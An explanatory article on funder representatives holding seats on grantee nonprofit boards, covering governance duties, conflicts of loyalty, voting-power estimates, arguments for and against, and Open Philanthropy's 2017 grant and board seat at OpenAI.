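# Funder Staff on the Boards and Advisory Bodies of the Organizations They Fund

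## What boards do and how funders come to sit on them

Foundations influence the organizations they support mainly by deciding whether to make a grant, how large it should be and what conditions to attach. Some also place an employee, an adviser or a close associate on the board of the organization that receives the grant (the grantee). A funder seat is a place on a grantee's governing board held by a funder's employee or chosen representative. Funder seats exist in many parts of philanthropy, but they matter particularly in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, because one funder supplies most of that field's philanthropic money. People disagree about whether a funder seat gives the funder a direct say over a grantee's strategy, beyond the influence its money already gives it, and about how well the usual safeguards work.

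### What a governing board decides

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board of directors or trustees legally controls it. According to BoardSource's guide for US nonprofits, *Board Responsibilities and Structures*, the board chooses and evaluates the chief executive, sets the mission, approves the annual budget and decides which programs fit the mission. The Charity Commission, the regulator in England and Wales, likewise says in its basic guidance, *The essential trustee*, that the trustees of larger charities should set the strategic aims and direction. The board also decides whether to merge or close the organization, though some organizations need the consent of their members or a regulator as well.

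Most boards leave daily management to the chief executive, but they cannot give away final responsibility for the organization. *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know*, by the law firm Adler & Colvin, describes a California case in which a board gave a manager complete control of the corporation's property and asked only for periodic reports. The court struck down the arrangement, holding that a board may grant authority to act but may not delegate "its function to govern."

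A single board member has one vote and, acting alone, normally has no authority over the staff. According to BoardSource, election by the existing members is by far the most common way to fill a board seat at a US public charity. Each member of such a board therefore helps choose future members, an influence that can outlast the member's own term.

### Members, observers and advisers

A board observer attends meetings and sees the papers but cannot vote. Observers are typical of venture-backed companies, where they represent the investors. *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* (Business Law Today, 2014) notes that there is little case law on their rights and duties. What an observer may do therefore depends on the agreement, and *Board Observers*, a guide from the law firm Stradley Ronon, urges both sides to write it out in detail. An advisory board is a separate group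 that gives advice and normally has no legal power to decide anything.

| Role | Vote | Board papers | Speaking | Director's duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing board member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board observer | No | Usually all of them | Usually to a limited extent | No |
| Advisory board member | Not on the governing board | Whatever the organization shares | Gives advice, usually outside board meetings | Normally no |

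A person's title is a poor guide to their role. In England and Wales, every properly appointed member of the body with ultimate authority over a charity is a trustee, whatever name the charity uses. In *What are the limits of the role of observers at board meetings?*, the Institute of Community Directors Australia takes the view that an observer has a board member's rights only if they can vote, stand for office or count toward the quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid decision).

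An observer seat gives a funder nearly all the information a director receives, but no vote. Observers also do not owe the grantee a director's legal duties, so a confidentiality agreement has to provide some of the protection that those duties would.

### Loyalty to two organizations

Two organizations have a board interlock when the same person holds a governing or senior role in both. That person can easily end up with different obligations to each.

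A board member's duty of loyalty is the legal duty to act in the interests of the organization whose board they sit on. BoardSource describes it as undivided allegiance when making decisions for that organization. A funder's representative owes the same duty as other board members. The Charity Commission tells trustees that, whoever appointed them, it is not their role to act on behalf of any particular group.

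A conflict of loyalty is a conflict between duties to two organizations, and it can exist without any personal gain. The April 2026 version of the Charity Commission's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest in a charity* lists a trustee's employer and the organization that appointed the trustee among the possible causes. OSCR, Scotland's charity regulator, calls the second kind an "appointment conflict" in *Conflict of interest* (2025).

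Recusal means withdrawing from a discussion or decision because of a conflict of interest. Someone with a low-risk conflict may stay in the room without voting, while someone with a serious one may have to leave before the discussion begins.

Suppose a program officer, the foundation employee who manages a set of grants, sits on a grantee's board. She is also the grant investigator, who examines a proposed grant and recommends whether to make it. At a board meeting, the treasurer reports that the main project is failing and that the cash will run out in four months. The chief executive wants a few weeks to find a solution before telling any funders. As a board member, the program officer should keep the discussion confidential if that serves the grantee, but she is about to advise her foundation on renewing the grant, and the foundation would certainly want to know. Leaving the room when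 the board discusses the renewal does not help, because she has already heard the news. She can press the board to tell the foundation, or pass the renewal to a colleague, who would then decide without the most important fact.

The National Center for Family Philanthropy, a US organization for family foundations, summarizes the legal problems in *Issues Grantmakers Should Consider Before Placing a Representative on a Grantee's Board* (2018). According to the summary, a program officer who sits on a grantee's board has a "triple conflict of interest," because her performance review may depend on how the project goes. She would also be monitoring, for the foundation, decisions she had helped make as a board member. Broad recusal is only a partial solution, because a representative who leaves for everything unrelated to the foundation's grant will struggle to do the rest of a board member's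 job.

### How a funder seat arises

The most explicit route is a term in the grant agreement. The sample clause that NCFP prints lets the foundation appoint a voting or non-voting representative, who need not be an employee, for the whole grant period. The grantee must take any steps its governing documents require, and nobody may remove or replace the representative without the foundation's approval. If the representative has a vote, the foundation, rather than the board, chooses one director and controls that director's removal until the grant ends.

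By 2012, the Draper Richards Kaplan Foundation, which backs young social enterprises, was placing an employee on every grantee's board for the three years of the grant, according to *Fund Helps Build the Boards of Grantee Organizations* (Wallace, 2012). Jenny Shilling Stein, the foundation's executive director, sat on the board of Kiva, a nonprofit that connects lenders with small entrepreneurs. In her first year she led a review of executive pay and oversaw an audit, each time with another board member who could take over later. The foundation had not always asked for seats. Without one, Stein said, it sometimes learned of a major decision only after the board had made it, and if it then objected it became "the big, bad funder." On the board she was "one of eight voices." Her argument is sensible, but it comes from the funder, and Wallace quotes no grantee on whether the funder's representative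 had more influence than the other members.

A grantee may also invite someone from its funder to join the board. The Council on Foundations' *Pros and Cons of Sharing Board Members With Grantees* starts from this case and gives reasonable arguments for accepting: the grantee gains the person's expertise, and the foundation gets to understand the work better. But a grantee that hopes for another grant has a further reason to invite its funder, so an invitation is weaker evidence that the grantee chose freely than it looks.

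A funder may come to sit on a board because it helped to found the organization. In a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, describe finding a gap in the field, recruiting a founder to fill it and helping the new project start quickly. The post does not mention board seats, but a new organization needs a first board, and the people who helped to create it are obvious candidates.

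A funder can also gain a board seat without anyone asking for one, when it hires a person who already sits on a grantee's board. Someone then has to decide whether the new employee should resign from the board. This is most likely in small fields where people often move between organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the funder's team members have close ties to organizations that benefit from its grants.

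### Employees, former employees, donors and relatives

Current employees have the closest working tie to a funder, which pays them, judges their performance and can give them instructions. That tie ends when they leave, though old friendships, a shared outlook and perhaps the hope of a grant may remain. A past job alone is therefore weak evidence that someone speaks for the funder. The distinction matters in AI safety, where people often move between funders and research groups. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving staff on AI strategy, had left during the year. He named the research organizations Forethought and METR as good places for that kind of work, some of which Coefficient can support.

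Donors who sit on a board themselves are giving their own money, and they can decide to stop without answering to an employer. Yet OSCR says that donating to a charity while serving as its trustee is not a conflict of interest. That is reasonable, since the donor gets nothing back and may owe no duty to a second organization, but it means conflict rules can miss the board member with the most leverage.

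Personal ties through relatives and close associates may be hard for outsiders to see. The Charity Commission counts spouses, wider family and friends as possible sources of a conflict of loyalty. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife became a research manager in December 2025 at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that Coefficient funds. Her position is a staff job, not a board seat.

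### Coefficient Giving and dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed in 2025, a little over $200 million came from other donors. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so a Coefficient employee on a grantee's board is the nearest thing the foundation has to a representative there.

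Coefficient provides a large share of AI safety philanthropy, but only rough figures exist. The 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million in 2025, or 72% of the roughly $554 million from all the funders in its table. Many of the entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and the Coefficient figure covers only published grants. For 2026, the table's expected amounts are $1 billion from Coefficient out of about $1.78 billion, or 56%. The share falls because other funders are growing too, notably Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this field in 2025. The $1 billion is uncertain. In spring 2026, Coefficient's recruiters expected about that much from Good Ventures, but Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically.

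A funder's seat on a board matters more when the organization depends on that funder. If ten funders each supply a tenth of a nonprofit's budget, its board can outvote one funder's employee and risk, at worst, a tenth of its income. If one funder supplies most of the budget, the other members have reason to give that employee's opinion more weight than a single vote deserves, because it may signal the terms of the next grant. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could step in should the main one withdraw, and he thinks this is often the case. He reports sitting in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and acknowledges that this gives him an interest in the matter. But Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More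 Funders* (2025) concedes part of his argument, noting that many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

However, if a dominant funder's presumed opinion can shape a plan when nobody from the funder is in the room, as in this anecdote, some of the influence people might attribute to a seat would exist without it.

### From prohibition to reserved seats

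Foundations have no common rule on taking seats on the boards of organizations they fund. Candid, a US nonprofit that collects information about philanthropy, describes the range of practices in *Should a Foundation Have a Seat on the Board?* but does not estimate how common each one is. Some grantmakers forbid their staff to serve on the board of any organization they support. Others reserve a seat, often for a senior employee or a trustee, on the board of every organization that receives significant long-term support. Many decide case by case. The coordinator of a network of venture philanthropists thought that a funder should never require a seat but should be willing to serve if asked. Another compromise is an ex officio role, in which the grantmaker takes part in board activities because of their position at the foundation but is not a full member.

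Funders' reasons for being wary of board seats differ as much as their rules. A corporate funder who stayed off boards told Candid that grantees "have to own" their organizations. A grantmaker who had served on several start-up boards warned colleagues that a funder's voice "carries disproportionate weight," and that staff will spend time chasing an offhand remark the funder may have forgotten. This is one person's experience, but the grantmaker had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

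A ban also lets staff decline a grantee's invitation without giving offense, as the Council on Foundations points out. Coefficient does not ban service on grantees' boards but generally discourages it, while the Gates Foundation sponsors some of its employees to serve. NCFP sees a better case for a seat at a start-up, which may need the help, than at a mature organization with an experienced board. For foundations that want oversight without a program officer on the board, NCFP suggests appointing a more senior employee or an independent person acceptable to both sides, or sending an observer who attends only when the board discusses the funded project. A foundation can also have no representative and rely on briefings from the grantee and the reports the grant agreement already requires.

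## How a seat could give a funder a say, and whether it should

A funder that pays for most of an organization's work has a say in that work, whoever sits on the board. A seat adds to this only if the funder achieves something through it that it would not have achieved through money, conversations with staff and the grantee's ordinary reports. This is hard to establish in a particular case, because it depends on what would have happened without the seat, and the best evidence is in minutes and emails that outsiders rarely see.

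The seat holder might cast a deciding vote, hear news early, make remarks that carry extra weight, help choose executives and future board members, or argue for the grantee inside the funder. Each possibility needs different evidence.

### The vote

On a board that decides by simple majority, one member's vote changes the result only when the other votes split evenly. Suppose a funder's employee holds one of five seats, and each of the other four members is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. Those four can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and six of these are two-two splits, so the employee has a 37.5% chance of deciding the outcome. On a board of nine, the other eight split evenly in 70 of 256 cases, so the chance falls to about 27%.

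This calculation gives the Penrose-Banzhaf measure of voting power. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that the measure assumes votes are uncorrelated and each voter is equally likely to choose either side. These assumptions are useful for comparing voting rules without regard to what the voters want, but board members of one charity usually want similar things. If each of the other four members favors a proposal with probability 0.8, the chance of a two-two split is 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or about 15%.

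| Funder's seats | Others evenly divided in their views | Others each 80% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 37.5% | 15% |
| One of nine | 27% | 5% |
| Two of five, voting together | 75% | 48% |
| Two of nine, voting together | 55% | 14% |

A second seat makes a large difference on a small board. On a board of five, two funder representatives who always vote together decide the outcome unless the other three members all vote against them. With three seats, the funder's representatives control every majority vote.

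In practice, boards rarely split on a vote. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and sat on its board and four others when he wrote *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. He describes boards of three to ten people, most of them with other jobs, who meet every few months and work through an agenda that comes largely from the staff. They rarely vote on anything that doesn't feel like a formality. Karnofsky gives no real examples, for reasons of discretion, but other evidence supports his account. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, studied the board minutes of 11 Israeli companies and found that boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of issues. On 99% of issues, management gave them a single option. Many hospital board members cannot remember a vote that was not unanimous, according to the American Hospital Association's *New Approaches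 to Effective Board Decision Making*.

The same company minutes show that boards were more active in other ways. Members asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on another 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. A funder's representative who wants to affect a decision will probably do so by asking a question well before any vote.

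An average over all votes can still mislead, because most votes matter little and a rare contested one, such as a vote to dismiss the chief executive, can matter a great deal. The clearest evidence that the seat holder's vote had an effect would be minutes showing that an important decision passed or failed by one vote, with the seat holder on the winning side. Emails could also show that other members dropped a proposal because they expected to lose by one vote.

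A record of always being on the winning side is much weaker evidence of influence. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) distinguishes a voter's influence, the chance that their vote is pivotal, from their "effect," which measures how strongly the result goes along with their vote. A persuasive observer with no vote has zero influence in this sense but a large effect. A voter who backs whichever side is expected to win also has a large effect, but isn't influential in the ordinary sense. If a funder's employee has never lost a vote, the other members may be following the funder, or the employee may be following them.

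### What a funder can do without a vote

If one funder provides 70% of an organization's $5 million budget and declines to renew, the organization must replace $3.5 million or shrink to less than a third of its size. The funder can do this without a board seat, however the directors vote. That gives it much more power than a 15% chance of casting the deciding vote.

*Advice for EA boards* (Wise, 2023) is guidance for organizations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has close ties to AI safety. Some of these organizations got most of their money from Open Philanthropy. Wise writes that such a funder has power similar to the board's even without a seat on it, and could force a change of leadership by threatening to pull its funding. She considers this dependence a more significant risk than having a funder's employee on a grantee's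 board.

Funders can come before an organization's own head without having a seat anywhere. In a reply to *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* on the forum LessWrong, a retired management consultant described a local government agency with about twenty administrators who reported to the outside bodies that paid for its services. When a new director asked them for summaries she could use to run the whole department, many refused, saying they had no time for more paperwork. She insisted, and members of the city council took the administrators' side, because neglecting the funders' reports could threaten the agency's income. This is one person's recollection of a public agency.

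However, money is a crude way to influence an organization. A funder that has already paid for three years may have little leverage until the renewal, and withdrawing can wreck an organization whose work it wants done. A sensible foundation would not threaten to withhold $3.5 million over the choice of an auditor. A seat is therefore most likely to add influence over decisions too small for such a threat, or over those the board makes before the funder would otherwise hear of them.

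### Early information and casual remarks

Jenny Shilling Stein complained that her foundation heard of major decisions only after a board had made them, and a seat can change that. To show that it did in a particular case, a researcher would need evidence that the funder acted on information it had only because of the seat, while the decision was still open. Suppose that on March 3 a board discusses closing a program, and on March 10 the funder offers money to keep it going. If the chief executive had also phoned the program officer about the possible closure, the seat added nothing. An observer without a vote would also have heard the board's discussion.

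A funder's remarks carry weight even in ordinary conversation, so their influence is harder to attribute to a seat. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* says that when the funder's staff suggest an activity, grantees occasionally return with a major proposal for it or change their plans. Some do so even when they think, for good reasons, that the activity is a bad idea. Open Philanthropy encourages its program officers to say when something is an offhand thought and to defer to the grantee's judgment. This account is fairly credible, because the funder had little to gain by admitting that its comments distort grantees' work.

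A seat gives the funder many more chances to make such remarks, including on budgets, hiring and programs that it does not pay for. Evidence of the seat's influence would be a change of plan that followed the funder's comment in a board meeting, on a subject it would not otherwise have discussed, when similar comments from other members led to no change.

A seat could also make the funder's opinion count for less. This is what Stein meant by being "one of eight voices." A chief executive alone with a program officer may not dare to disagree, but at a board meeting seven other people can. If Stein is right, there should be cases where a board listened to the funder's representative and then decided otherwise. Documented cases would be better evidence than the representative's own impression of being treated as an equal.

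A board member may sometimes have little chance to influence strategy. *Who sets my org's agenda?*, by the founder of ALTER, a nonprofit whose work includes AI safety, describes a good board meeting, with prepared members and thoughtful questions, that set no strategic direction. The founder proposes the plans, funders limit them by earmarking money for broad areas such as AI policy or biosecurity, and the board reacts afterwards. The founder thinks this is natural for research organizations, where the main difficulty is judging which questions are worth pursuing. In organizations that exist to carry out donors' priorities, funders set much more of the agenda. Founders may underestimate how much they choose projects with funders in mind, but if this description is right, a funder who joined ALTER's board would mostly hear about plans that already existed.

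### Choosing executives and successors

A seat probably adds most to a funder's influence when the board is choosing people. A dominant funder can force out a chief executive by threatening to withdraw its money, but the directors still appoint the next one. A funder without a seat can state a preference or object to a candidate, while one with an employee on the board can also have that person suggest candidates, interview them and help compare the finalists.

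Karnofsky thinks a board's most fundamental job is to evaluate the chief executive. He also thinks members should take the lead on adding and removing board members, on agreements that would reduce the board's own powers, and on risks that could bring the organization down. On most other matters, he wants them to advise and not interfere. A funder's representative who followed this advice might say little for years and still have a large part in deciding who runs the organization.

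The evidence would be a record of who sat on the search committee, who proposed the successful candidate and whether other members preferred someone else. For board seats, it would be a record of who suggested the new members and how many came from the funder. When a funder's employee steps down and a colleague takes over, the funder may regard the seat as its own, or the board may simply have found the colleague useful. NCFP's sample grant clause removes this doubt because it gives the funder the seat by contract.

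Board size matters for this channel too. *Unweirding Boards*, which draws on about 30 conversations with founders, board members and staff at EA organizations, reports that boards had between two and nine members. If a two-person board elects its own members, a funder's employee on it has half the votes on any new member.

### Advocacy inside the funder

A funder's staff member who sits on a grantee's board may come to know and like the organization, and argue for it when the funder decides on grants. This seems to give the grantee a say over the funder, but it also gives the grantee's chief executive a strong reason to keep that board member happy, and so to adopt plans the board member is likely to defend.

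Open Philanthropy found that requests for its staff to sit on boards were often effectively about fundraising. eJewishPhilanthropy's *A Person on Two Missions?* notes that organizations often offer seats to major funders to keep them giving, and asks how a board could then remove such a funder. Even a term limit may not help, since the funder might stop giving when the term ends.

Advocacy would show up in the funder's internal memos, or in renewals that were faster or larger than those for comparable organizations without a seat holder. Showing that this gave the funder a say would also require signs that the grantee had changed its plans to please its advocate. But program officers defend their favorite grantees even without sitting on any board. Masaoka (2011) cites findings by the governance researcher Bill Ryan that program officers associated "effective" grants with those whose proposals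 they had influenced most. Perhaps their involvement improved the proposals, or perhaps people think well of work they helped to shape. Either way, a program officer's enthusiasm for a grantee after joining its board is weak evidence that the seat caused it, unless the enthusiasm was weaker before.

### The case for funder seats

Nathan Young (2023) opened a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum with *It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards*, which reversed his earlier opinion. He had thought it wrong for the person who leads on a grant to sit on the recipient's board, until several people whose judgment he trusted told him that this was normal practice, particularly in America. A main example was Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to the charity Effective Ventures and sat on its board. Young argued that a seat helps ensure that money goes where the funder intends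 and lets the funder ask questions when they matter instead of at a later funding meeting.

Young also suggested that a funder with a seat might attach fewer conditions to its grants. This is plausible, since a funder that can see what is happening has less need to set terms in advance. But he offered no evidence, and the seat can itself be a condition of the grant, as in NCFP's sample clause. Supporters could test the claim by comparing a funder's grant agreements with and without seats.

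Wise adds that a board sometimes discusses legally privileged information, such as a lawyer's advice about a dispute, which it could not share with a funder without a seat. If the funder would refuse to support an organization whose workings it could not understand, a seat may be the only way for the organization to keep the grant. The benefit is limited because the board member still has a duty of confidentiality, and may be able to reassure colleagues at the funder without being free to tell them why.

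Karnofsky thinks a good board member would get the chief executive replaced if that were best for the mission, and otherwise leave them in place. He thinks many boards instead choose celebrities, fundraisers or people who value their friendship with the chief executive too much to start a conflict. Major funders are one of his examples of people who might care enough to have the difficult conversation. Karnofsky was himself a funder, but his argument is good. A funder's employee does not depend on the chief executive for a job, and nobody outside a typical nonprofit board can dismiss its members for neglecting their duties. However, the argument is weaker if other suitable people are available, and it does not require that the funder choose them.

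Funders may also improve an organization by getting closely involved. Letts and Ryan (2003) studied funders who combined strategic advice with reliable funding and close attention to whether their interests matched the grantee's. They asked whether better performance justified funders using more power, and proposed that funder and grantee should be accountable to each other. That is a sensible aim, but difficult to achieve when only the funder can end the relationship without risking its own survival.

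### Are funders like investors?

In reply to Young, Shakeel Hashim compared funders to major investors in companies, who often take board seats to see, and have some control over, how their money is used. A commenter called Larks answered the worry about divided loyalty with the example of private equity firms, which buy and manage companies with other people's money. The firms' employees often sit on those companies' boards and owe duties both to the company's other investors and to the fund's investors.

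Another commenter, Jason, thought this was a good analogy but saw two important differences. First, investors in private equity funds are usually sophisticated people who know about the arrangement and want it, so one can infer their consent. Second, everyone involved wants to make money, which is "universally quantifiable in a way that charitable impact is not," so investors who disagree about how to make a profit can still see whether there is one.

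Karnofsky had made much the same observation about boards in general. His example is a charity whose mission is to "help animals everywhere." One board member might take this to mean helping as many animals as possible, which could favor work on farm animals, while another might want to continue the charity's traditional work. They would judge the same chief executive differently. A funder's employee could therefore steer the organization toward the funder's priorities while sincerely believing the mission requires it. The duty of loyalty gives little protection here, because the board member thinks they are fulfilling it.

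Another difference is that shareholders own the company and can replace its board, while a grant buys no share of a charity. The comparison with investors shows why a funder might reasonably want a seat and why the role need not be improper, but it doesn't give the funder a right to one.

### The case against

The most immediate drawback is that people speak less candidly when a funder's representative is in the room. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in the memorandum that NCFP publishes, warns of a "chilling effect" on board discussions. Even a question about how the organization is doing gets a less candid answer, and discussions of budgets, key staff and other potential funders may suffer too. Wise suggests that the other members might have a private channel or hold some meetings without the funder. This could help, but the more serious business they do without the funder, the less the seat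 provides the oversight that justified it.

Holding roles at several organizations creates problems beyond board meetings. Wise notes that people may hesitate to criticize someone who could affect their chances of a job or a grant at several organizations, and that a scandal involving that person can affect all those organizations at once. Both problems are worse in a small field with one dominant funder.

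When several board members have ties to a funder, the concern becomes that the funder could control the charity. In the 2023 debate, a commenter called ezrah was content for one person to represent Open Philanthropy's interests, but worried about boards where the other members and executives also had strong ties to it. Such a charity might look independent but in practice be run like a company's subsidiary. Jason considered one funder-linked seat in five close to neutral, but would probably oppose one on a smaller board. The voting figures support his concern about small boards, though he did not rely on them. They understate ezrah's concern, because a funder's former employees and friends may agree with it without being told to.

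The objection to funder seats is stronger when the grant investigator holds the seat. Suppose a program officer recommends a grant for a training program, joins the grantee's board and votes for an ambitious expansion. A year later the program is in trouble, and her foundation asks her whether the grantee managed the money well. To answer honestly, she may have to include her own vote. Arnold & Porter describe this as "overseeing his or her own decisions." The foundation has lost the outside judgment it relies on a program officer to provide.

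Participants in the debate drew nearly the same distinction. A commenter called lilly thought that a funder could reasonably sit on a grantee's board, but not if the same person also made the grants. Jason saw a conflict in helping to propose a grant and then recommending whether to fund it, though he thought the ultimate donor could waive it. A wealthy couple can do that, but a charity that raises money from the public has no practical way to ask all its donors, and in that case Jason would probably not allow the arrangement. A donor's informed consent also protects only the donor. The grantee's other board members still have to decide how frankly to speak in front of the person who will recommend their next grant.

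Arnold & Porter suggests a senior employee or an independent outsider as a substitute for the program officer. Either would avoid having one person review their own decisions. An outsider might also allow franker discussion, since they have no formal tie to the funder. A senior employee could make discussion less frank, because they may have more power over the next grant than the program officer does.

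## OpenAI: a board seat as part of a $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab a little over a year old. The money was for general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would jointly oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. On its public page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, not from the money. It therefore disclosed in advance that it wanted influence at OpenAI and how it hoped to use it.

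### What each side wanted

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the larger grant. Years later, a commenter who had looked through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky gave a similar account in an online discussion. The commenter wrote that Sam Altman, who co-chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk, would have loved Open Philanthropy to join in but was not trying to sell a board seat to close a deal. In June 2015, Altman had suggested that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, be one of five people governing the planned lab, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

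Open Philanthropy wanted to be closely involved with a lab that was openly trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If such AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to affect the outcome far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It had also disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis, at its launch, on distributing AI broadly, because it thought some breakthroughs might have to be kept secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, but it would not have been surprised if new ones arose.

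Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff and other meetings. Few outside directors spend that much time at an organization, and a large donor might have arranged the same visits without a seat. The plan thus combined a director's powers with the influence of being there often. Karnofsky expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), intensive analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

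The grant was large for OpenAI, but the lab could have survived without it. The Verge's summary of OpenAI's 2017 tax return gives revenue of about $33 million, so one year's $10 million from the grant equaled about 30% of that. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's own count, the lab received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors during its years as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a little over a fifth of those donations. A funder in this position has some leverage but cannot credibly threaten to close the organization, so a board seat might add more to its influence than it would at a grantee with only one major donor.

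### Advisers and housemates

Open Philanthropy ended the page by disclosing its relationships with OpenAI staff. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy later stopped publishing such disclosures.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates based largely on its technical advisers' views, and that it had consulted advisers again while considering the grant. It did not name the advisers, so it is unclear whether Amodei and Christiano advised on a grant to their own employer.

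The disclosure was unusually frank, but the page describes no recusal or other step to manage the conflicts. It also does not name the grant investigator, so readers cannot tell whether Karnofsky recommended the grant that put him on the board. If someone else at Open Philanthropy investigated the grant, that person was assessing a plan to give their own boss a new role.

These ties also make it harder to tell what the board seat added. Someone who lives with two of a lab's researchers has many chances to hear its news and argue about its plans, even if he is not a director. Open Philanthropy considered the existing friendships an advantage because they would help the two organizations communicate.

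### Whether the partnership changed OpenAI

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership had made concrete differences to OpenAI's activities or changed the funder's own thinking. It would also consider whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading labs and how far the two organizations agreed about the risks of advanced AI. It planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewal.

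Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would remain a leading lab. By the time of a 2026 trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Concrete differences are much harder to establish. Some events after Karnofsky joined match his aims. In January 2018, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the lab should put increasing effort into safety and give governments trusted policy advice, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That April, OpenAI published a charter with long-term safety among its principles. Karnofsky may have strengthened these commitments, but the lab's leaders had talked about safety before he arrived. Altman called it "a first-class requirement" in his 2015 proposal, and OpenAI listed building a safety team among its accomplishments in its tax return for 2016, the year before the grant.

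The commenter who had consulted Karnofsky described him as "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter was unsure what could legally be made public and warned that it is hard to show what any one director changed. The account plausibly describes a useful board member, but it doesn't include a decision that would have gone differently without him.

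Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and beneficial. He also thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He gave no example of a decision he had affected. He described the arrangement as "getting a board seat for Open Philanthropy for a few years," which suggests that he regarded the seat as the funder's and not merely his own. That view is compatible with loyalty to OpenAI as long as the two organizations wanted the same thing.

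A critic of the grant has pointed out that Karnofsky apparently did not know about OpenAI's nondisparagement agreements, which forbid former staff to criticize the company. When someone raised the subject in 2022, he replied that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and had not signed one himself. He had been a director for about four years, and his role included governance. Boards rarely read employees' exit papers, and OpenAI may have introduced the agreements late in his term or afterwards. Still, a director closely overseeing how the lab treated internal criticism might have been expected to know.

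Supporters have also credited the grant with later events. When OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, one of them wrote that the grant seemed to have been worthwhile. Another participant replied that the promise covered computing power OpenAI already had, and that the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate it would grow more than 300-fold in four years, making a fifth of the 2023 amount tiny by comparison in 2027. Karnofsky had also left the board two years before the promise.

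### The 2017 argument about becoming a company

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman brought to light the best-documented episode from Karnofsky's time on the board. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the lab's nonprofit mission. In 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported. The case made many of the founders' early emails public.

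In the summer of 2017, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI, and Musk wanted control of it. On September 20, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, warned Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that discussions were over. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and by September 22 Brockman and Sutskever had agreed to continue with it.

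That evening Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, sent him a summary of what Altman had told her. According to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a much larger donation if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had made no firm commitment. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million.

If this is accurate, a funder's representative on the board tried to influence one of the most important decisions in OpenAI's history by talking about money. He could have made the same offer without a board seat. The seat may have helped him learn of the plan early enough to object, but he might also have learned of it through his weekly visits or his housemates.

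The offer probably did not decide the matter, since the quarrel over Musk's control is enough to explain why the plan collapsed. Zilis did not record when Karnofsky spoke to Altman, so the prospect of more money could have made the nonprofit look more viable before the collapse, or it could have come up afterwards. Her account is also second-hand, and Altman had a reason to sound hopeful about donations when talking to an associate of his largest donor. A gift on that scale evidently never arrived, because OpenAI's total from all donors other than Musk was only a little over $90 million.

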